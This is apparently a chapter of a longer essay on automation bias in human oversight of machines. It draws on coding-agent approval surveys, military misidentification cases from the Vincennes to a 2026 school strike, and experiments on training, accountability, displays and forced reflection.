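*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Yet 61% of this group often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so carefully reviewing the code may come too late to prevent the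 harm.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

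Approving an action without close review can still be sensible, since many actions are harmless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of these, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. The rational account predicts this pattern. But a third said they had become less careful over time, as learned carelessness would also predict. One of the 18 practitioners the researchers interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

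Pilots describe more consistent habits, at least where their instructions are clear. Bhana used the incident reports to write survey questions for 273 pilots at a US airline. About 89% said they checked the programmed route against the flight plan or clearance at least 86% of the time. Only 20% said they checked the automation's mode that often after an interruption. The airline's manual had strong emphasis on checking the route but very little on interruptions, and Bhana concluded that clear written procedures reduce complacency. But pilots may also have learned from the manual which answer was expected, so the survey cannot show whether it changed their behaviour or only their answers.

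Self-reports also miss errors that the person never discovered. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 115 of 116 respondents had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, but they could not report bugs that were still hidden. Only a quarter said that they thoroughly read every line before running it. People also have different standards for what counts as careful. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent more time than usual. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than those who rated themselves lower. An employer would probably learn little by asking potential supervisors how carefully they check.

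Bode and Watts (2021) studied air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control*, using a catalogue of 28 weapon systems and a detailed analysis of four involved in failures, including the Patriot shootdowns. They argue that automation has changed operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, the systems are too fast and the tasks too complex for operators to exercise deliberate control. Militaries have meanwhile come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding that it was acceptable.

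The catalogue is good evidence that armed forces have handed many functions to machines, but it does not show how operators use them. The four cases show that supervision can fail badly. Bode and Watts chose them because aircraft were lost, so the cases cannot show how often operators stopped a machine from making the same mistake. Bode and Watts want states to open their current practices to scrutiny. Records of both refused and approved engagements would be especially useful, because investigators can sometimes establish afterwards what an aircraft was and so identify errors that an approval log does not mark.

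## Accidents and near misses under automated direction

After a fatal accident, investigators can question the crew and may have recordings of what the machine displayed. They can use this evidence to try to work out whether the crew believed the display, ignored it or misread it. In the best-known case, the display was correct but the crew believed something else.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. It was a scheduled flight to Dubai, and its route passed close to the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

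The ship's Aegis combat system can launch missiles by itself, but that morning people identified the aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

The mistake began with a transponder, a device on an aircraft that answers radio queries with an identifying code. A sailor reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings of the flight contain only an airliner-type code, and the sailor had probably left his query pointed at the airport, where a military aircraft answered it. He also looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. The crew broadcast warnings and got no reply. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards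 the ship and gaining speed, when it was at about 12,000 feet and climbing.

Once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, a sailor relaying the aircraft's movements seems to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfilment". The crew had reasons to expect an attack. According to CSET, intelligence had suggested one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier.

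The crew's error looks much more like confirmation bias and an inferred intention than deference to a machine. If the crew had believed the altitudes that Aegis recorded, they would have had good reason to hold fire. Equipment did supply the first misleading cue, since the F-14 code probably came from a real aircraft, but a sailor attributed it to the wrong one. CSET says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the recordings support only a weaker claim. Military aircraft can also send the type of code that the airliner sent, so a person still had to decide what it was.

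The best rival explanation is a bad display. Cummings points out that the screen did not show how fast a target's height was changing, so operators had to work it out in their heads or on paper, during a battle, by comparing readings taken at different times. Aegis showed the airliner's height rising but did not explicitly indicate that it was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the Navy look at displaying whether a track was ascending or descending.

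Later analysts proposed that the crew had mixed up two track numbers. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a descending US Navy aircraft elsewhere. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read accurate figures for the wrong aircraft. An ordinary slip like this could explain the error without unconscious distortion, although a crew that expected an attack would have been less likely to question the figures.

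The frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same airliner, and its captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because his crew had detected no fighter radar from it. So people could reach the right conclusion from the available evidence, but the *Sides* was not in the gunfight and its captain could give the aircraft more attention. Some critics of the inquiry blame Rogers for getting into that gunfight, which would mean he created some of the time pressure himself. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

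The airliner did not answer the warnings, but it could not hear those on the military channel, and its pilots might not have realised that the others were meant for them. CSET quotes a 1991 Navy training manual which warns that identification equipment may be faulty, but also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct response doesn't come. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what Rogers's crew had learned, but it shows that a crew can treat a missing response as evidence of an attack because they were instructed to.

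### Patriot, 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns, the machine was wrong. On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Some later accounts, including Sharkey's and Cummings's, date these events to 2004, the year Britain published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado.

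Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew thought it was heading for them. They queried its transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder had failed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they lacked the wider picture that other units could have given them. The British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide. This is longer than the ten seconds that Cummings gives for vetoing Patriot's decisions, perhaps because the two figures refer to different modes.

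According to the British inquiry, the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also found that Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing.

This is not clearly a commission error, because the crew had little information that contradicted the label. They might have questioned it from general knowledge, since anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft and Iraq's air force did not fly in that war. But nobody could be sure of that in the first few days, and the British inquiry found that the crew had trained for generic threats rather than those they would meet in Iraq.

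In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes how the battery in the F/A-18 case had its system in automatic mode but its launchers on standby, so that they couldn't fire. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. On this account, the people involved misunderstood what the machine would do next. Nobody accepted a recommendation to launch, so preventing this kind of failure requires a different remedy.

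In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. CSET summarises the board's explanation as a series of human and machine failures that coincided. The board thought that Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, which makes sense against a heavy missile attack. But the war involved only nine engagements with ballistic missiles, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

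This imbalance greatly affects how far a crew should trust a label. If Patriot recognised every real missile and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false labels alongside the nine true ones, so nearly a third of its "missile" labels would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, fewer than one label in 200 would have been wrong. A level of trust that suits the second case would be far too high in the first.

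After the shootdowns, the Army asked John Hawley to study the operators' part in them. He blamed automation that had left people with a poorly defined job, and training that did not prepare them to do it. In his view, crews were nominally in control but trusted the machine uncritically. CSET reports that critics said the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. It also notes that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, so a person had confirmed the attack on the wrongly identified track. Requiring this confirmation did not help if operators had learned to give it routinely.

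Hawley's explanation fits the British findings on training, which can give a crew reasons to doubt the system's label for a target. But more sceptical operators would also have needed a way to check the label, such as a working radio link. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, at the risk of being hit, but they couldn't look up a flight plan or ask another unit to confirm what they saw.

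CSET compares the Army, which leaned towards trusting Patriot, with the Navy, which leaned towards human judgement when using the similar Aegis system. Both approaches ended in deadly mistakes. The comparison cannot show which is safer, because the accidents happened 15 years apart in very different combat conditions, and two or three shootdowns are too few to compare.

In a more recent Navy failure, in December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other. According to Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer in the same group of ships, who noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others had treated as an incoming missile.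 The officer could see that the identification was wrong but was not the person deciding whether to fire.

### The school at Minab, 2026

Something similar happened over a much longer period before the strike on Minab, a town in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the town's Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school (Associated Press, 2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 people killed, 123 of them children.

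The school was a fixed building beside a Revolutionary Guard base that was probably on a target list the US had compiled over decades, so nobody had to identify the school in seconds. According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), reviewers would have looked over such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a shared compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick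 thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

The Decoder also cites a report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence. Old images would then be only part of the explanation, because somebody must also have overlooked the fence or not known what it meant.

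The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets and plan strikes. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials have disagreed about whether the system had anything to do with the school.

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The same month, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

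In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal review and gave AI a larger role. Its sources said some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. A Russian summary of the investigation, Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), lists this along with outdated intelligence and satellite images that nobody had updated in time. Another summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), also mentions staffing cuts. Its headline is misleading, since the review apparently treated reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes.

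Both sets of sources could be right. People created the database entry and failed to correct it, and Maven may then have presented it to staff as a recommended target. Staff who accepted it would have made a commission error, since contrary information was easy to find. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that an internet search could have raised doubts. But trusting an old entry is automation bias only if staff relied on the machine's recommendation instead of checking. They might have accepted the same entry just as readily from a colleague with a paper list, and nobody has published evidence about that.

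Haste is the best alternative explanation to automation bias. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If the officials had been deferring to the software, they would probably have followed its warnings as well as its recommendations. Haste would explain both ignoring the warnings and accepting the targets, because both save time.

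The number of reviewers would then matter more than the hours available. Suppose a proper check of one target takes half an hour, so a thousand targets need 500 hours. Twenty-one people could finish in two days of 12-hour shifts, but five people could check only 240 targets in that time. The pace of the campaign made a shortage of reviewers more likely. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military mainly used such systems to generate as many potential targets as possible.

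An optional process called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, could also have caught the error. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July 2026 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October. Until it does, the public has to rely mostly on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame either the software or its users. Bloomberg's sources deserve some extra weight because they were involved in the review and spoke six months later than Albergotti's. The outdated database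 entry is the best-supported cause, since nearly every account includes it. Excessive trust in Maven is a plausible further cause, but its importance is unknown.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the same war, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report produced with a chatbot. The report circulated in the spring, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 2026).

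An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

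The analyst may well have shown automation bias. There is no sign that the analyst had only seconds to decide, and other people later found the mistake by examining the intelligence behind the report. But nobody has said publicly whether the analyst read that intelligence. As in Manzey's life-support experiment, the analyst could have skipped the evidence, looked at it without understanding it, or understood it and believed the chatbot anyway.

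The people who received the report made a different mistake. If they thought a human analyst had written it in the usual way, they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format rather than a machine, so automation bias cannot explain their mistake. The second use of AI probably made things worse by removing signs of where the conclusion came from. Schuler reports that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information generated by AI.

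People have made much the same error without a chatbot. In 1993, US officials said that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. A chatbot may produce such a false report faster and in more convincing prose.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders can't judge how wrong the chatbot was or how easily the analyst could have noticed the error. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The story is still good evidence that a later check can stop an error if there is time for one, as there is when preparing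 to board a ship but not in a missile launch.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. They soon reported four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov doubted the warning, and within about five minutes he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missiles.

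Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would invite retaliation without preventing it. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Staff watching for visible signs of the missiles couldn't confirm them, and ground radar showed nothing, although it was too early for radar to detect them. He also cited a gut feeling and said he had been far from sure.

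Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was good. Suppose there was one chance in 10,000 of an attack that night and one in 1,000 of a false alarm that looked like five missiles. If every real attack looked like that, the odds would be ten to one in favour of a false alarm. If only one real attack in 100 were so small, the odds would rise to 1,000 to one. He could refine his estimate this way without new information because he knew what an attack should look like.

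Like Petrov, the *Vincennes* crew believed something that their machine did not report, but they wrongly expected an attack. Petrov's case therefore does not show that supervisors should generally be more like him. The table compares the situations that people faced in five of the cases.

| Case | Was the machine's output right? | Other information people could use | Danger of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
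| *Vincennes* | Yes, about the aircraft's height | An airline timetable | An attack on the ship |
| Tornado | No | Very little | A missile hitting the battery |
| Minab | No, if Maven recommended the old entry | Newer images and the school's website | Little, because the building could not move |
| Chinese ship | No | The original intelligence | The cargo might reach its destination |
| Petrov | No | Knowledge of what an attack should look like | Less warning for Soviet leaders |

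Petrov had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked. He had trained as an engineer and knew the warning system's weaknesses, and any missiles would have taken nearly half an hour to arrive. His job was to report, so he did not have to choose between firing and being hit. The Patriot crew might have died within a minute if they had wrongly doubted the label.

The doubters in these cases also used their expectations differently. Petrov accepted that his screen showed five missiles but asked whether a real attack would look like that. On the *Vincennes*, people reported a descent that had not happened, so their expectations seem to have changed the readings they reported. An operator who questions what a reading means can still change their mind after the next one, but misreporting a reading misleads everyone else in the room.

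Retelling has probably exaggerated the story. Petrov's account became public years later, and he may have reconstructed some of his reasons, as the pilots in Mosier's study did when they remembered cues that had never appeared. Some experts on Soviet forces doubt that one satellite warning would have led to a launch, because commanders would have wanted confirmation from other sources. On that view, Petrov made a good judgement under pressure, but others might have stopped the error if he had not.

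### Hindsight and selection

Readers of these cases know how they ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975 by having people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won said they would have given it 57% based on the same description.

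The analyst's note about Minab is an obvious clue now, but in 2019 it was one record among a great many. Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by finding someone who judged the same evidence before the outcome was known. The captain of the *Sides* is one such person, although his situation was calmer. Investigators could also show the recordings to other crews, mixed with recordings of real attacks, and see how many would fire.

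Selection bias is harder to correct. Inquiries cover what went wrong, as pilots' incident reports do, and include little about the many airliners that crews tracked and left alone. The record of near misses is even less complete, because the public learns of them only if someone discloses them.

Patriot's 2003 record is more informative than most because the totals are known, but the error rate depends heavily on which total is used. The system shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, so the risk to a pilot on a single flight was roughly one in 20,000. But it fired at only eleven targets, the two aircraft and the nine missiles, so 18% of the decisions to fire were wrong.

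To learn how readily crews accepted Patriot's mistakes, investigators would also have to count the friendly aircraft that Patriot mislabelled but crews did not shoot down. If it mislabelled only the two that were shot down, crews stopped none of its errors. If it mislabelled 40, including those two, crews stopped 95% of its errors, which would make them a fairly good check.

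## Tests of training, accountability, displays and forced reflection

Experimenters have tried to help people catch more of a machine's errors by training them beforehand, holding them accountable for their decisions, changing the display and forcing them to think before answering. Few of these experiments measured how long the method took, which matters because an air-defence operator with ten seconds to decide can't use one that takes a minute.

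### Warnings and a second crew member

Skitka tested several remedies in one follow-up to the gauge-watching experiment. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, and Skitka first explained to them that people rely too much on such aids and described the omission and commission errors that result. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

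| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told they must check, and taught about automation bias | 2.59 |

The lesson about bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always right. Skitka reports that the lesson also worked significantly better than ordering students to check, but this is less certain because scores varied so much within each group that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

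The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error, and the lesson did not reduce omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same difference between the two kinds of error when they published the experiment in 2000. A wrong instruction may remind trained students to look at the gauges, but they get no such reminder when the aid gives no instruction.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's one-third reduction from a simple lesson is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the reduction is still useful.

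Pairs made as many errors as students working alone. On average, students missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people with that miss rate had watched independently, they would both have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, so the second person in a pair was not an independent check.

One reason may be that Skitka gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to stand in for their other duties. Another is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when sharing a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. A second operator might help more if they had no other work and used a different source of information, such as the radio, but Skitka did not test this.

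### Practice with an aid that fails

People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students on the life-support simulation from Manzey's other experiments. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten faults in training.

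The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. When it first failed to announce a fault, 80% of those who had only heard the warning missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When it failed to announce another fault soon afterwards, 22% and 18% missed it. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure on the job what the others had learned in training, so the main benefit of the training was that students first experienced a failure when it could do no harm.

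The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students accepted its answer, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that had the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent.

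So people seem to learn to distrust a particular function of a machine rather than the whole machine. An air-defence crew that has trained only with false "hostile" labels may still miss a missile that the system doesn't flag, so the crew needs practice with both kinds of failure.

How long the benefit lasts is less clear. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who experienced an early failure were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis, but nearly all of the difference came from short sessions. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students who had experienced the failure accepted the wrong one, compared with six of the 22 who had not. After 20 correct diagnoses, the figures were two and three. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit faded, but they are also poor evidence that it would last for months.

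The extra care added little time when the aid reported a fault. Manzey's students who had seen an early failure did not take significantly longer to check each diagnosis. Bahner's students who had experienced silent failures opened about a third more readings per minute than the others, but only while the aid was reporting no problem. An operator at a console could do this kind of checking between alarms.

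### Planted errors

Airports keep giving their screeners such experience during ordinary work through threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, and after the screener responds or fails to respond, it reveals that the item was not real.

People tend to overlook things they rarely see. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. To counter this, Wolfe's group later gave people short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on their answers. People then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again, but partly because they had become readier to report one, which also means more false alarms.

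Planted errors can also make checking worthwhile for an operator who monitors rationally. In the earlier example, an aid that was right 99.9% of the time was worth checking only if accepting an error was more than 1,250 times as bad as having to do a check. Adding 20 planted errors to every 1,000 recommendations raises the share of wrong ones to about 2% and lowers the threshold to about 61 times. This works only if missing a planted error is about as serious for the operator as missing a real one.

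Planted errors also let an employer count how many mistakes each operator accepts, which an approval log can't show. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked this way.

Planting errors is easier at an airport than in air defence. A screener fooled by a fake gun delays one passenger. An air defence crew fooled by a fake missile might launch a real missile at it, or be looking at it when a real attack arrives. The system would have to reliably block launches at fake tracks, and the tracks would probably have to appear in quiet periods, which might teach crews to check carefully only then.

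### Accountability

People might check more if they think they will have to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another experiment published in 2000. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. The effect probably depends heavily on what people are accountable for, because an operator who has to explain every delay has a good reason not to check.

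*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment closer to weapons control, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Their aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The result is encouraging, although each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students. Even the better aid was wrong one time in five, so careful students would soon have learned that checking was worthwhile.

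Professionals may respond less to accountability. Mosier and colleagues tried to make airline pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect, perhaps because the pilots already expected to answer for their mistakes.

Accountability can also encourage people to say what their superiors want to hear. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically mainly when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect questions about how they decided and not just about the result. A Patriot crew whose commanders openly favoured trusting the system would have known that they were less likely to be criticised for trusting it.

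The extra care that accountability prompts takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy were slower. They also shared more resources with the agent, so accountability may make people more cooperative towards a machine as well as more careful.

### Displays that inform, command or admit doubt

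The icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared a status display, which showed where the ice was, with a command display, which showed how to respond. Mistakes about the ice's location are dangerous because the right response to a stalled tail is nearly the opposite of the right response to a stalled wing. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display, and nine had no aid. The aids were right 70% of the time.

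Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in a paper on the wider icing project, report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At 70% reliability, the overall stall rate would be about 39%, so the pilots would have stalled less often without any aid. With these stall rates, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the rate without one. The true figure is probably higher, since pilots would have more reason to follow a more reliable aid and less reason to notice its errors.

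In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may therefore be better than command displays in dangerous work, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot with a status display still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the aircraft doesn't feel as it should.

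Bragg and colleagues make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where a quick command may be better even if it is sometimes wrong. They favour status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when there is more time. This advice doesn't settle the choice in air defence, where decisions are urgent and a wrong action can kill people.

An aid can also display its confidence level. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence level change as they flew. The pilots who saw these changes had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, which suggests that they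 were not simply more hesitant.

A confidence figure helps people choose what to check. In the earlier example of an aid with three errors in 100 recommendations, 60 random checks caught an average of 1.44 errors. If the aid marked ten recommendations as doubtful and two of the errors were among them, checking those ten would catch an average of 1.6.

However, the confidence figure comes from the same software as the recommendation, so it isn't an independent check. Patriot's overly broad rules might have labelled the British Tornado a missile with high confidence, and displaying that confidence would then have made the crew less likely to question the label.

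### Explanations

An explanation could help people spot bad advice, or it could make that advice more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites evidence that explanations can increase acceptance even when the recommendation is wrong. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias. They warn that both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

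The best clue to when explanations work comes from five experiments with 731 people, in which Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes. *AI Watchdog* also describes these experiments. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. In a large maze, following a path the AI has drawn is much quicker than finding one, so the drawing makes checking worthwhile, but in a small maze it saves hardly any effort.

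The rational account predicts this, since a good explanation makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* also cites research in which showing people part of an AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, and showing them the complete solution, which gave them more to check, reduced it further.

At an air-defence console, the explanation "fast, descending, no reply" would repeat the inputs the classifier used and leave the operator no better able to tell an attacker from an airliner. Showing civilian air routes under the track might let the operator see at a glance that the label is doubtful. This would be closer to verification because the routes come from a separate source.

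### Forced reflection

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a rule that doctors must name an alternative serve the same purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People either gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited for the advice to appear, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing an explanation with the advice. But people tended to like and trust a design less if they performed better with it, so an employer that chose the most popular design might get worse performance.

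The designs mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, those who enjoy demanding thought. Others can presumably spend the extra time without thinking any harder, and in Evans and Stanovich's theory, time to deliberate has no effect unless the person uses it.

But in a later test reported in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The designs failed particularly among people low in need for cognition. The subject may be part of the reason. People who think longer about an ingredient or a sum can often work out the right answer, but they can't work out a patient's future behaviour this way, because a pause gives them time to use what they know but no new information.

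It may help to tell people what to think about during the pause. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital-punishment experiment with two added instructions. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, but this made no real difference. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favoured the evidence for their own side, and their views did not become more extreme.

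This technique, called "consider the opposite", also reduces anchoring. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after mentioning a high or low price. That price had less influence on experts who first had to think of reasons it might be wrong.

An operator could ask which readings would look different if the "hostile" track were an airliner. The descent might look the same, but the identification signal would probably differ, so the signal is the reading to check. This question also addresses positive testing, because the operator has to compare two explanations instead of looking only for signs of an attack.

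The technique can backfire when people struggle to find counterarguments. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that thinking of two ways an event could have turned out differently reduced hindsight bias, but trying to think of ten increased it. People apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few good alternatives. An operator who can't think of a reason for doubt in a few seconds might likewise become more confident in the label.

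### How much time each remedy needs

The table sorts the remedies by when an operator could use them. Because so few experiments measured time, most of these classifications are estimates.

| Remedy | When it could work | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson about automation bias | Only in advance | Training |
| Practice with failures | Only in advance | Training with both silent failures and wrong advice |
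| Planted errors | Only in advance, during quiet parts of a shift | Responding to each planted error |
| Accountability | Set up in advance, but more useful with ten minutes than ten seconds | More careful decisions |
| Second person | Ten minutes, if the person has separate information | Comparing what the two people know |
| Status display | Ten seconds, for someone who has practised the response | Choosing an action |
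| Confidence display | Ten seconds | Reading the figure, then checking doubtful cases |
| Explanation | Ten seconds if it makes the error visible, otherwise ten minutes | Following the explanation |
| Own answer first, delay or advice on request | Ten minutes | Thinking before using the advice |
| Consider the opposite | Ten minutes, or perhaps ten seconds with a rehearsed question | Finding and testing an alternative |

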